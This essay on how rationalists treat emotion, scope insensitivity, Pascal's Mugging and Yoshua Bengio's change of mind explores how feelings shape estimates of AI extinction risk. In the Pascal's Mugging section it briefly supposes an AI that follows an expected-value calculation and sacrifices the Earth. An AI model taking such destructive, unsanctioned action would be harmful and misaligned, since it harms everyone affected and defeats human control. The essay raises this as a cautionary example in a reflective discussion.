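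Galef objects to Spock mostly because he never checks his record and learns from it. Quillette's review of her book *The Scout Mindset* (2021) says that her approach "does not set aside emotion" and that she doesn't dispute Hume's view of reason as a slave to the passions.

People who argue that AI is dangerous have used the same material. *Why Spock is Not Rational* is a chapter of an online book about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI quickly becomes far more capable than people. It retells Galef's examples and adds that if exciting music makes you more likely to go for a run, the rational thing is to put it on. The chapter is included because readers need to agree on how to reason before they discuss something as difficult as AI, so rejecting Spock is part of the book's case for taking AI risk seriously.

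### Yudkowsky and the hot iron

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and was one of the first people to argue at length that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In a 2007 essay quoted in *Feeling (instrumentally) Rational*, he wrote that he could find no theorem of probability theory proving that he should appear "ice-cold and expressionless". He called an emotion irrational if it rests on mistaken beliefs, "or rather, on mistake-producing epistemic conduct", meaning habits of thought that tend to lead to error.

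Yudkowsky's example is an iron approaching your face. It is a mistake to be afraid because you wrongly believe the iron is hot, and also a mistake to be calm because you wrongly believe it is cool. On this view, calm is an emotional state like any other and isn't the sensible default. Someone who is relaxed about AI because of a careless mistake is as irrational as someone who is terrified because of one. He also thought that learning to reason better can make feelings stronger, because people sometimes deny facts to avoid the feelings that would follow.

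The two halves of his definition can lead to different conclusions about the iron. Suppose you have just watched it steam a shirt, and somebody swaps it for a cold one while you are looking away. Your belief that it is hot is mistaken, but you reached it reasonably, so your fear is irrational by the first half of the definition but not by the second. The words "or rather" suggest that Yudkowsky preferred the second half, which is also more sensible, since you could not have known about the swap. But his example mentions only whether the belief is true.

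Yudkowsky's definition, like Hume's, doesn't count a passenger's fear as irrational if she knows that flying is safe. Galef's version might, because it covers emotions based only implicitly on a false picture of the world. Galef could also call the fear irrational simply because it keeps the passenger from going where she wants.

The 2007 essay also clearly states the belief reading. Yudkowsky imagines someone who thinks that a goblin in the closet ties their shoelaces together. They may be furious with the goblin or not mind at all, but either way they should expect to find the same thing when they open the closet, because what happens in there doesn't depend on their mood. He admits that thinking this clearly may take some effort. Not everyone on LessWrong agrees that emotion and reason are compatible. The economist Robin Hanson added that strong emotions can also bias people's beliefs,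 and another reader expected that a mind like ours but without emotions would do better on average.

### Sadness about a high estimate of doom

*Feeling (instrumentally) Rational* objects that Yudkowsky applied the wrong standard. Beliefs can be accurate or inaccurate, but no theorem shows that a person should feel sad when things get worse. On this view, the only sensible question about an emotion is whether it helps the person who has it. The example is sadness about a high "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will end in catastrophe. The sadness may fit the estimate perfectly and still make the person less productive at reducing the danger. It also gives them a reason to talk themselves into a lower estimate.

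One reader replied that people can't decide what emotions to have, so it makes no sense to judge emotions as if they were actions. The answer was that people can influence their emotions indirectly, as they can other things in the world. Another reader thought the whole disagreement was about how to use the word "rational".

That is partly true, but the two standards can lead to different advice. By Yudkowsky's standard, a researcher with good grounds to think catastrophe is likely has no reason to feel less sad. By the other standard, she should try to feel better if sadness is slowing her down. But the easiest way to feel better is to stop looking at the evidence. A third reader pointed out that someone who avoids thinking about the true probability of catastrophe, so as not to be sad, may end up working on things that don't reduce it.

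Emotion could therefore push an estimate of AI risk down as well as up. A critic who suspects that fear has inflated someone's P(doom) also has to consider that the person may have lowered it to avoid frightening themselves.

### Hunger that feels like anger

Wentworth set out to describe the attitude to emotion that rationalists typically share. He starts from the word "hangry". A hungry man finds everyone around him stupid and inconsiderate, and he feels that his anger is justified. Then he eats, and it no longer seems so. In *Generalized Hangriness*, Wentworth draws three lessons from this:

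1. An emotion makes a claim, which may be true or false. The hungry man's anger amounts to the claim that other people are behaving badly.
2. A false claim can still be informative. The people around him have done nothing wrong, but he does need food.
3. The useful question is therefore what the emotion indicates, setting aside what it claims.

Wentworth suggests imagining the emotion as a person or a cute animal and asking what is bothering it. He imagines his own anger as a character called Angie, who rants about a badly documented piece of software and then admits to being tired. The software may well be bad, but he needs a break or a nap.

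This differs from Yudkowsky's approach, which helps a person judge whether an emotion is justified but not what to do with one that isn't. This one also helps keep feelings from distorting a judgement, since a person who knows she is tired can discount the gloom that comes with tiredness. Hunger is an unusually easy case, though, because the hungry man can eat a sandwich and see within about twenty minutes whether he is still angry. Nobody can run a similar test on dread about AI, which might come from exhaustion, loneliness or a correct reading of the evidence.

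LessWrong's editors marked the post as "curated", a sign of approval, so the attitude is at least respectable there. Wentworth expected people to dispute that the attitude was standard, and the comments are mixed. One reader objected that Wentworth deals mainly with unpleasant emotions, although pleasant ones can mislead too. The same reader doubted that most rationalists would give up a happy mood just because it was wrong. This is a serious objection to any claim that the method produces accurate beliefs, because someone who questions her dread but never her excitement will end up too optimistic. Another reader wrote that emotions are good at making people say untrue things, and that this is one reason rationalists become "particularly scared of their emotions".

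A member quoted in *Emotions and Reality* doubted that emotions are reliable signals. The member argued that evolution shaped them for a way of life that has mostly disappeared, and that culture has since added habits, some of them harmful. The member called the result "deranged self-contradictory bundles of heuristics" (heuristics are rough rules of thumb). If so, a person who asks what her dread is about may sometimes come up with an answer even though the dread isn't about anything.

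### Mistaking suppression for skill

*Emotions*, an entry in LessWrong's own reference pages, tells readers to embrace an emotion that fits the situation and says that "only when emotion isn't appropriate should it be suppressed". Wentworth says almost the opposite, that a person shouldn't dismiss or ignore even a misleading emotion. The experiments on emotion regulation support Wentworth here, since simply trying not to feel something had no effect on average.

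Suppression can also be hard to notice. The LessWrong user Hazard describes this in *How to Ignore Your Emotions (while also thinking you're awesome at emotions)*. As a child, Hazard believed that one should either fix a problem or stop worrying about it. On a camping trip, the person in charge of food forgot half of it, leaving only milk for breakfast. Hazard decided to stop being upset, did so, and took this as proof of great emotional skill. Years later, Hazard alternated between busy, cheerful weeks and weekends of what the post calls an "amorphous blob of gray badness" with no apparent cause.

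Hazard used to check for upset thoughts and, when there were none, conclude that there was no upset feeling. Hazard also knew from books that repressing emotions was a mistake, and assumed that knowing this was enough to avoid it. So a rationalist can sincerely agree with everything Galef says about Spock and still behave rather like him.

Several readers recognised themselves. One had taken up meditation in high school to cope with stress, learned to feel detached from their own body, and was proud of this until they found out it was a disorder. Another discovered a similar detachment at about ten and felt numb and miserable by the end of college. These accounts can't show how common the problem is among rationalists or whether it is more common among them than among other people. The habits began in childhood or at school, so the community probably didn't cause them, though it may attract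 people who have them.

Hazard's story still weakens any defense of the belief reading that relies on introspection. A person who says that fear isn't affecting her estimate of AI risk has probably looked inward and found no fear, but Hazard did the same and was wrong.

*Refining Generalized Hangriness* expresses the same worry from outside the community. Its author admires much of what rationalists do, but had hesitated to post on LessWrong because of how some of them approach emotions. Wentworth's essay made it seem possible to raise the subject.

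Some members like the Vulcans more than Galef does. In the playful post *On Straw Vulcan Rationality*, a member named Brienne argues that Spock is a bad Vulcan, insecure about his human half. Proper Vulcans have more violent emotions than humans and learned to master them because they had nearly destroyed their planet. One reader asked how a Vulcan whose emotions never affect his actions would differ in practice from one who has none. Another wondered whether anyone would like to wear robes and study emotional control on a mountain.

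The question about the two Vulcans is a good test of the control reading. If control means that emotions never influence action, the Vulcans have control, but they also can't learn anything from their emotions. Galef and Wentworth want a less strict kind of control, in which a person checks whether a feeling should influence her before letting it.

### What the Center for Applied Rationality taught and measured

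Galef co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which has tried to teach this at four-day workshops. By 2013 she felt that CFAR's view of rationality had moved away from the usual one on LessWrong, as she explained in *Three ways CFAR has changed my view of rationality*. A reader of Brienne's post summed up one difference as CFAR caring more about emotions.

One reason was that teaching people about biases hadn't done much for them. In his Astral Codex Ten *Book Review* of Galef's *The Scout Mindset*, Scott Alexander says that this disappointment is why CFAR existed, and that Galef gives three of the book's five parts to the emotional side of thinking clearly. He quotes her story about a friend she had treated inconsiderately. For a week she kept telling herself she needn't apologise. Then she asked how she would do it if she had to, drafted a bearable apology in her head, and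 found it easy to see that she should apologise. She concluded that having a plan for what to do if something is true weakens the urge to deny it.

This example fits the belief reading and adds a method. Galef made the unwelcome conclusion less frightening and then judged it again, rather than overcoming her guilt by willpower. Someone who can't bear to ask whether AI is dangerous could try the same thing by first working out what they would do if it were. But one story about an apology is weak evidence that the method would work for a threat to everyone alive.

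In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, CFAR's report on its own results, Keys writes that the workshops taught that emotions are sources of information and motivation. The workshops included techniques for bringing emotions, goals and behaviour into line with one another, and drew on research finding that suppressing emotions generally doesn't help while reframing a situation often does. Keys surveyed people shortly before a workshop and about a year afterwards. Of the 196 who answered the first survey, 135 answered the second.

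Their emotional stability, measured by a standard personality questionnaire, rose by *d* = 0.13. That would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to about the 55th. CFAR also asked whether emotions mostly helped or hindered people as they pursued their goals. The answers improved more than any other measure in the study, including satisfaction with work, which rose by *d* = 0.36.

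Keys acknowledges the study's weaknesses. It had no control group, so people might have improved anyway as they got older, or because they had signed up at a low point. Nearly a third of them didn't answer the second survey. A small randomised trial in 2012 had also found a gain in emotional stability, which makes it somewhat more likely that the workshops helped. The answers about whether emotions help are less convincing, because people were judging their own emotional skill. Hazard, for example, would probably have answered positively while ignoring most emotions.

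The study provides even less evidence on the belief reading. Keys included tests for four reasoning errors, but the tests for three of them didn't detect the error in the group at all, so they couldn't show an improvement. The test for the fourth was a puzzle. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who isn't married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, whether or not Anne is married. Of those who got the puzzle before the workshop, 34% answered correctly, compared with 43% of those who got it afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The puzzle also isn't upsetting, so even a clear improvement wouldn't have shown that people had learned to judge a frightening question accurately.

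## Judging very large numbers of deaths by feeling and by arithmetic

The best evidence for distrusting one's feelings about AI risk comes from experiments on how people respond to large numbers. Dread is a good way to judge how serious a danger is only if it grows with the number of people who would die, and often it hardly changes. However, many of these experiments measured how much people cared about a loss, while the belief reading is about how likely people think the loss is.

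### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Exxon expected the authorities to calculate damages partly from surveys that ask people how much they would pay to prevent harm to nature, a method called contingent valuation. The company hired a team of economists to investigate the method.

*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports a survey about waterfowl that die after landing in ponds of waste oil. At two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta, 1,205 adults filled in a questionnaire stating how much they would pay for rules requiring covers on the ponds. The three versions of the questionnaire differed only in whether the covers would prevent 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 deaths a year.

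*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) reports average answers of $80, $78 and $88, which is 4 cents a bird in the smallest version and less than a twentieth of a cent in the largest. People who offer 10% more for a hundred times as many birds have barely responded to the number. Nobody should expect the answers to rise in exact proportion, though, since 200,000 birds would then cost each household $8,000.

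The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and put a price on how that image makes them feel. The image is the same however many birds there are. Other researchers think people pay for the warm glow of having helped, or have a fixed sum in mind for "the environment" and offer it whatever they are asked. Desvousges and colleagues wrote that they had not determined the cause.

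The finding that such surveys are too unreliable to decide what a company should pay was obviously in Exxon's interest. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, says Exxon applied no pressure, but the researchers knew their findings might end up in court. The answers also depended heavily on how the team asked. In a companion experiment about oil spills, 34% of people asked a yes-or-no question about paying $1,000 said yes, while only 3% of those who named their own figure went that high. If the dollar amounts are so unstable, they are also a poor measure of feeling.

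Defenders of the method admit that surveys can produce this insensitivity but argue that better design can usually avoid it. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, Richard Carson counted over 30 tests for it that used separate groups of people, disputing the claim that hardly anyone except Exxon and Kahneman had run such tests. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked people in Norway about preventing Arctic oil spills of four sizes, and their main analysis was ambiguous about whether the responses were sensitive to size.

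Human deaths can produce a similar pattern. In a 1995 study that Yudkowsky cites, Carson and Robert Mitchell asked what people would pay to remove a risk from chlorinated drinking water. When the stated risk was about 600 times as high, people offered about four times as much ($15.23 instead of $3.78). The biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi described the same limit in himself. He said he would risk his life for one suffering man but was "unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million."

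### Compassion for one child and for two

The psychologist Paul Slovic has argued that compassion can shrink as the number of victims grows, perhaps starting with the second. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) asked 208 Swedish students how much they would give to Save the Children. Each student saw a photograph and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl facing starvation, or Moussa, a nine-year-old boy, or both. Students who saw one child offered an average of 37.7 kronor, while those who saw two offered an average of 26.3 kronor for both children together.

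That money was hypothetical. The researchers then paid another 168 students 70 kronor each for an unrelated survey and invited them to donate some of it. Students gave an average of 24.5 kronor for one child and 21.5 for two, a difference that is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which checks only for a decrease. They also reported less positive feelings about giving to two children. Västfjäll and colleagues think this explains the smaller donations, but the students rated their feelings after donating, so giving more may have made them feel better about themselves.

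Closely related experiments have not replicated well. A well-known earlier result was that people give more to a victim with a name and face than to an anonymous one, at least when there is only one victim. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) tested this on 2,003 Americans in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, and FORRT, which keeps an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as a failure. The psychologist Feldman, who worked on that replication, cites a reanalysis of earlier experiments that put the correlation between identifying a victim and giving at 0.002, or almost zero. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports several experiments in which identifying a child made people feel more but did not make them more willing to donate. This fits poorly with Slovic's theory that the feeling leads people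 to give.

*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) made the related claim that people think saving a fixed number of lives does more good when fewer lives are at risk overall. They would value saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 above saving 4,500 out of 250,000. According to FORRT, three attempts to repeat the paper's first study, reported in *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), found the opposite.

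So there is little reason to believe that compassion reliably falls as numbers rise. But some of these failures support the more modest claim that it doesn't rise much. *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no difference between charitable appeals about one victim and appeals about many. If more victims add nothing to what people give, their generosity is as insensitive to numbers as it was in the bird survey.

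### Dread, vividness and familiarity

People can also judge how risky or beneficial something is by how good or bad it feels, which is called the affect heuristic. Yudkowsky summarises experiments on it that Melissa Finucane and colleagues published in 2000. They told people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power, then asked them to rate both. People who learned that the risks were high rated the benefits lower, and people who learned that the benefits were low rated the risks higher. The link between the two ratings was much stronger when people had to answer quickly.

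This makes sense if people consult one overall feeling to answer both questions. But it is a mistake, because useful technologies are often also dangerous. In a 2001 study by Yoav Ganzach, financial analysts made the same mistake with unfamiliar shares, expecting good ones to have both high returns and low risk. With familiar shares, they correctly expected higher returns to come with higher risk.

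Yudkowsky writes that he made this mistake about AI. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected the greatest benefits from AI and felt "not the least anxiety" about it. After working through the details, he still expected great benefits, but AI was the technology that worried him most. This is one person's account of himself, but if it is accurate, liking the technology had made him too calm about it.

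How easily people can picture a danger also affects how they judge it. In a 1993 experiment, Eric Johnson and colleagues asked business students due to travel to Bangkok what they would pay for insurance against terrorism. The students offered an average of $17.19 to cover the flight home, $13.90 for flights in both directions and $7.44 for the entire trip, even though the last policy included everything covered by the other two. A bomb on the plane home is easier to picture than terrorism at some point during the trip.

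People also judge risks by what they have heard about and lived through. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, Americans wrongly judged murder to be a more common cause of death than diabetes or stomach cancer. A later study found that such errors closely matched what newspapers reported. On flood plains, people who have seen several small floods tend to treat the worst of them as the worst that can happen.

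Loewenstein, the economist who wrote about hunger and other visceral states, also proposed an idea called "risk as feelings" with three colleagues in 2001. People judge how likely and how harmful a danger is, but they also react to it emotionally. Their emotional reaction depends on how vividly they imagine the outcome, how soon it might come and whether they have been through anything like it, and only weakly on its probability. When the judgement and the emotion conflict, the emotion often decides what people do. Loxton, for example, knew that flying was safer but drove to Los Angeles anyway.

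The affect heuristic counts against the belief reading of the override claim, because the feeling distorts the estimate itself. In risk as feelings, a person can make a good estimate and still act on a conflicting feeling, which is a problem for the control reading.

Dread and familiarity may have opposite effects on how people judge the risk from AI. It is natural to dread a new technology that might escape human control, but people have no past case of AI causing human extinction to remember, and many know it mainly as a tool for everyday tasks like writing emails.

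### What people think about human extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he thought the difference between the two wars was bigger, because only extinction would also prevent everything humanity might have gone on to do.

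In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public a version of Parfit's question, with catastrophes that kill 80% or 100% of people. They asked everyone who ranked the outcomes in the expected order which difference between outcomes was greater. The table shows the percentage who agreed with Parfit, including results for several variations given to other participants.

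| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children instead | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but survivors would go on to a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims of the catastrophe because they feel strongly for them, and neglect the long-term consequences. The zebra result supports this, since people presumably feel less for zebras. The sterilisation result is weaker evidence because the difference among Americans was not statistically significant.

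The majority's answer is arithmetically correct if only living people count. With eight billion people alive, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and the second kills another 1.6 billion, so the first difference is greater. The disagreement with Parfit is about whether people who might never exist should also count, and no survey can settle that. But a single reminder about the future doubled the percentage who agreed with him, so many of those who disagreed may never have considered the question.

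Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people how likely they think extinction is and what they would do about it. The median American put the chance at 5% this century, and the median Chinese participant at 15%. The median American said the chance would have to be 30% for extinction to deserve society's highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. Americans who ranked eight issues put extinction sixth on average, below law and order and above transport.

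A 5% chance that eight billion people die equals 400 million deaths on average, so Coleman and colleagues tried to get people to think about the numbers. In one experiment, they first asked some participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be to deserve top priority. When then asked the same about human extinction, these participants gave a median threshold of 9.5%, compared with 20% among the others. But when they had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare, they favoured preventing extinction no more than the others did.

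In another experiment, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Most passed the practice questions, and the researchers then told them to apply the method to extinction. The trained participants' priorities were almost identical to those of untrained participants, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction was lower, at 5% instead of 12%.

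People may have fixed priorities that calculation doesn't change. They may also have good reasons that the questions didn't cover, such as doubting that anyone knows how to spend the money well. The experiments didn't vary how frightened people were, and they covered extinction from any cause, so they can't show how fear affects estimates of AI risk. But they suggest that a short lesson in calculation is not enough to change what people want done.

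### Yudkowsky's case for calculating

Much of Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, reviews experiments like these for people who study extinction. He argues that the brain cannot feel grief a thousand times as strong as that of one funeral, so it "cannot multiply by six billion", roughly the world's population at the time. People who want their concern to match the number of lives at stake therefore have to do the multiplication on paper.

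Suppose a project would cut the risk of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is:

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

"Expected" means the average over many imagined repetitions. The project saves everyone in one case out of a million and makes no difference in the rest. Most people would feel little about a one-in-a-million change, but an expected 8,000 lives is more than many good charities can hope to save. Someone comparing the project with a hospital that would certainly save 1,000 people might instinctively choose the hospital, and the calculation gives her a reason to reconsider. She could still prefer the hospital if she dislikes relying on small chances, since maximising the expected number of lives is only one theory of how to choose under uncertainty.

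The multiplication is easy, but it is hard to find out whether the project cuts the risk by one in a million or one in a billion. If the cut is one in a billion, the project saves eight lives. Arithmetic can't settle which figure is right, and neither can feelings, because the two figures feel much the same.

Yudkowsky's chapter warns at length about overconfident probability estimates, based partly on a 1977 experiment in which people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right only 90% of the time. He therefore trusts tiny probabilities when they come from actuarial data or a well-tested model, as with lottery tickets, but not when they come from an expert's sense of confidence. He distrusts his own confidence too. He had once put a 90% chance on AI being developed between 2005 and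 2025, with a peak in 2018, and by 2006 this seemed to him "complete gibberish".

### Five dollars to save more people than there are atoms

The expected number of lives at stake is far larger if future people count. Schubert and colleagues quote an estimate by Bostrom that humanity's future could hold at least ten thousand trillion (10^16) lives. By that estimate, a donation with a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction saves 10,000 lives in expectation, more than a hospital that would save 9,000 for certain. It's hard to imagine how anyone could know that a donation had a one in a trillion chance of working rather than none.

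Yudkowsky took this to its extreme in October 2007 in *Pascal’s Mugging*, a post named after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God. A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to create and kill a gigantic number of simulated people. He is almost certainly lying. But suppose the listener admits some tiny chance that he isn't, and becomes more sceptical each time he raises the number:

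| Deaths threatened | Chance that the threat is real | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1 in 10^15 | 100,000 |
| 10^30 | 1 in 10^20 | 10 billion |
| 10^50 | 1 in 10^30 | 10^20 |

By the second row, the expected deaths from refusing exceed the world's population. The mugger can continue this way because huge numbers are easy to name. Yudkowsky's own example is 3^^^^3. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of threes with that many levels, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

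Under a common way of formalising Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, a claim's probability can shrink much more slowly than its number of victims grows. The method halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra binary digit needed to describe it. If adding another ^ takes ten more digits, the probability falls by a factor of about 1,000, while the number of victims rises by a factor too large to write out. Yudkowsky thought people would laugh at the mugger, but worried that an AI that simply followed this calculation might sacrifice the Earth for a tiny chance of saving 3^^^^3 people.

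One of several replies from readers of the post was that the probabilities cancel out, because the mugger is as likely to kill everyone if he gets the money as if he doesn't. Another reader objected that people do what they say slightly more often than chance. Any imbalance, multiplied by such a large number, is enough to decide the matter.

Another reply was that whoever invents the largest number can exploit anyone who gives in to such threats. This is a good practical reason to refuse as a policy, but it doesn't show where the calculation went wrong, since losing five dollars again and again would be worth it if the lives were real.

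A person could also make the probability shrink as fast as the number of victims grows. Yudkowsky examined this in a 2013 sequel, *Pascal's Muggle*, and found that no evidence a human could gather would convince someone who starts with a low enough probability. That person would have to go on thinking the stranger is a fraud even after he snaps his fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear.

The remaining options are to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, or to put a ceiling on how much any outcome can matter. A cut-off is simple, but people can get around it by dividing up a risk. If a thousand donors each reduce a danger by one in a million, together they reduce it by one in a thousand, yet each could dismiss their own contribution as too small. A ceiling avoids this problem and also defeats the mugger's argument, because a tiny chance of a limited loss adds up to a tiny expected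 loss. But near the ceiling, additional deaths hardly count, so someone who accepts a ceiling on principle would treat deaths in uncomfortably the same way as the shoppers in Atlanta treated birds.

Yudkowsky had no solution in 2007. He wrote that it did not feel to him as though all those lives were really at stake, and that he would sooner question his "grasp of 'rationality'" than pay. Although he had urged people a year earlier not to let feelings limit their concern for large numbers, here he trusted a feeling over the largest number in the argument.

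### Pinker's chain of assumptions

In 2023 the psychologist Steven Pinker complained that people who fear extinction by AI reason in a similarly unanchored way. In a dialogue with the commentator Richard Hanania, quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, he said that they start from a couple of assumptions and keep "throwing in one dubious assumption after another" until they are far from anything plausible. He said that each step "exponentiates our ignorance", and called this an occupational hazard of communities that pride themselves on brainpower.

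Pinker is right that the more independent assumptions an argument needs, the less likely they are to all be true. If it needs ten and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about one in a thousand. People are bad at noticing this because details make a story more convincing while making it less likely. Yudkowsky makes the same point in his chapter and warns against detailed scenarios of doom.

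But the chapter also applies this reasoning to reassurances about AI. Someone who says that AI is safe because companies will test it properly, governments will regulate it, and rivals will cooperate is also relying on a chain of steps. And extinction has many possible causes, only one of which has to happen. With seven independent dangers that each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%. The strength of Pinker's complaint therefore depends on whether the argument about AI needs all its steps or has several routes to the same outcome. Finding out requires examining each step, which Pinker doesn't do in his paragraph.

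The other reply is that refusing to calculate is also a judgement. A government that declines to estimate the risk from AI, and spends nothing on reducing it, has still decided that the risk isn't worth the money, but without giving a figure that others could criticise. This rebuts the view that doing nothing is neutral, though Pinker still doesn't have to accept a number that someone else has made up.

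Many people who worry about extinction would say they aren't relying on tiny probabilities. Coleman and colleagues cite a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk whose median estimate of the risk this century was 6%. If that is roughly right, governments can justify acting without counting Bostrom's trillions of future people. But even if the danger is large, the chance that one donor's gift prevents extinction may be tiny.

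### When a conclusion feels wrong

When an argument leads to a conclusion that feels absurd, either the feeling or the argument could be mistaken. One way to decide which is to change one part of the case and see whether the feeling changes.

Suppose the mugger threatens to use his magic powers to kill just one person. Most people would still refuse to pay, even though five dollars is very little for a human life. They don't believe him, and the calculation gives them no reason to. So their resistance can't come from an inability to imagine 3^^^^3 deaths.

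One way to test a reaction to the extinction project is to change where the one-in-a-million figure comes from. A vaccine that large trials had shown to cut each person's risk of death by one in a million would save about 8,000 lives if given to eight billion people, and few would find that calculation suspicious. Someone who accepts the vaccine but balks at the project is objecting to something other than the multiplication. They may dislike all-or-nothing gambles, which is a preference about risk, or they may doubt the figure because it came from somebody's opinion. That doubt is worth taking seriously as a sign of a weak premise. The bird case is different because people had no more reason to doubt the larger numbers than the smaller ones, yet they offered about the same amount.

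Even so, a feeling that a claim is absurd is only a reason to examine it more closely. Yudkowsky recounts that when Leo Szilard suggested that a nuclear chain reaction could power a weapon, Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" and considered the possibility too remote to investigate. Careful calculation can also be wrong. The physicists who planned the Castle Bravo bomb test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction in lithium-7. They could find the missing reaction afterwards because the test had not caused a global catastrophe.

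## Yoshua Bengio's change of mind about AI risk

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, is one of the pioneers of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Until 2023 he thought AI research was on a good course, but he is now one of the best-known people warning that AI could wipe out humanity. He has written openly about how he felt as his views changed, and says he failed for years to keep his feelings from distorting his judgement. This makes his case useful for examining the belief reading, the claim that people can keep feelings from distorting a judgement of fact.

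### From Russell's book to ChatGPT

Bengio described his change of mind in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote it partly to correct the BBC, which had reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He had only said that the situation was emotionally hard for people who had built their identity around bringing something good to society.

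Some years earlier he had read a draft of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that people could lose control of superhuman AI. Bengio understood the argument intellectually but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career. He kept working and felt good about his work. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened.

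When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found some, but within a month or two it had impressed him. It had mostly mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was better at deliberate reasoning, apparently without any new design principle. Bengio had been working for over two years on his own way of giving AI that ability. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

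Bengio also came to agree with Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, that human-level AI would automatically lead to superhuman AI, because computers can pass on what they learn far faster than people, who convey about 39 bits a second in speech. He realised how cheaply someone could turn a harmless chatbot into a malicious one. After reading more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

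Russell's argument was the same in 2023 as in 2019. Bengio's view of how soon it would matter had changed the most, and this could explain his earlier calm without appealing to emotion. Someone who thinks a danger is a century away can reasonably keep working. But "decades to centuries" includes dates within his students' lifetimes, and Bengio says he was "somehow looking the other way".

Bengio's feelings changed as well. He found it painful to think that his work might be destructive, and some days he wished he could brush the thought away. He wrote that he could not "rationally reject the catastrophic possibilities" or ignore his empathy for his 20-month-old grandson, whom he loved very much, and for everyone else whose lives AI might ruin.

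The dates suggest that Bengio's love for his grandson does not fully explain his fear of AI. The child was 20 months old in August 2023, so he was born around December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out, and Bengio still began by looking for ChatGPT's mistakes. Love may have mattered more afterwards, by making it harder for him to ignore the danger again once he thought it was near.

### A stricter standard for unwelcome conclusions

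In motivated reasoning, people steer their reasoning towards a conclusion they want, usually without noticing. People can rarely believe something just because they want to, but they can demand more proof of what they don't want to hear. In a 1992 experiment, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test their saliva for an enzyme deficiency, using a strip of paper that never changed colour. Some students believed an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. The second group waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

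A double standard like this can produce a biased conclusion even if every rejection is justified. Suppose a researcher has two equally good sets of five papers, one suggesting that AI is dangerous and the other suggesting that it isn't. Careful checking would reveal a serious flaw in two papers from each set. If he checks them all, he keeps three on each side. If he checks only the alarming papers because he dislikes their conclusion, he keeps three of those and all five reassuring ones.

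Bengio's search for ChatGPT's failures may have been an example, although any good scientist would test a surprising system. It would be more informative to know whether he ever looked as hard for flaws in the view that human-level AI was a century away.

Bengio was blunter about this three years later, in an open letter of October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He wrote that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved. He had told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a fix in time.

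In his 2023 account, Bengio gave more weight to his old estimate of when human-level AI would arrive and to arguments that many of his colleagues accepted, while in 2026 he gave more weight to self-deception. The later account may be more honest, or three years of warning people about AI may have made his old view look worse to him than it was. The later account also suits the letter's purpose of persuading researchers at AI companies that they may have deceived themselves in the same way.

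### Whether intelligence helps

Bengio wondered in 2023 how AI researchers, almost all of them "incredibly smart and devoted", could disagree so much about the danger. Most of the evidence suggests that intelligence doesn't protect people from motivated reasoning, which gives outsiders less reason to simply trust the cleverest researchers.

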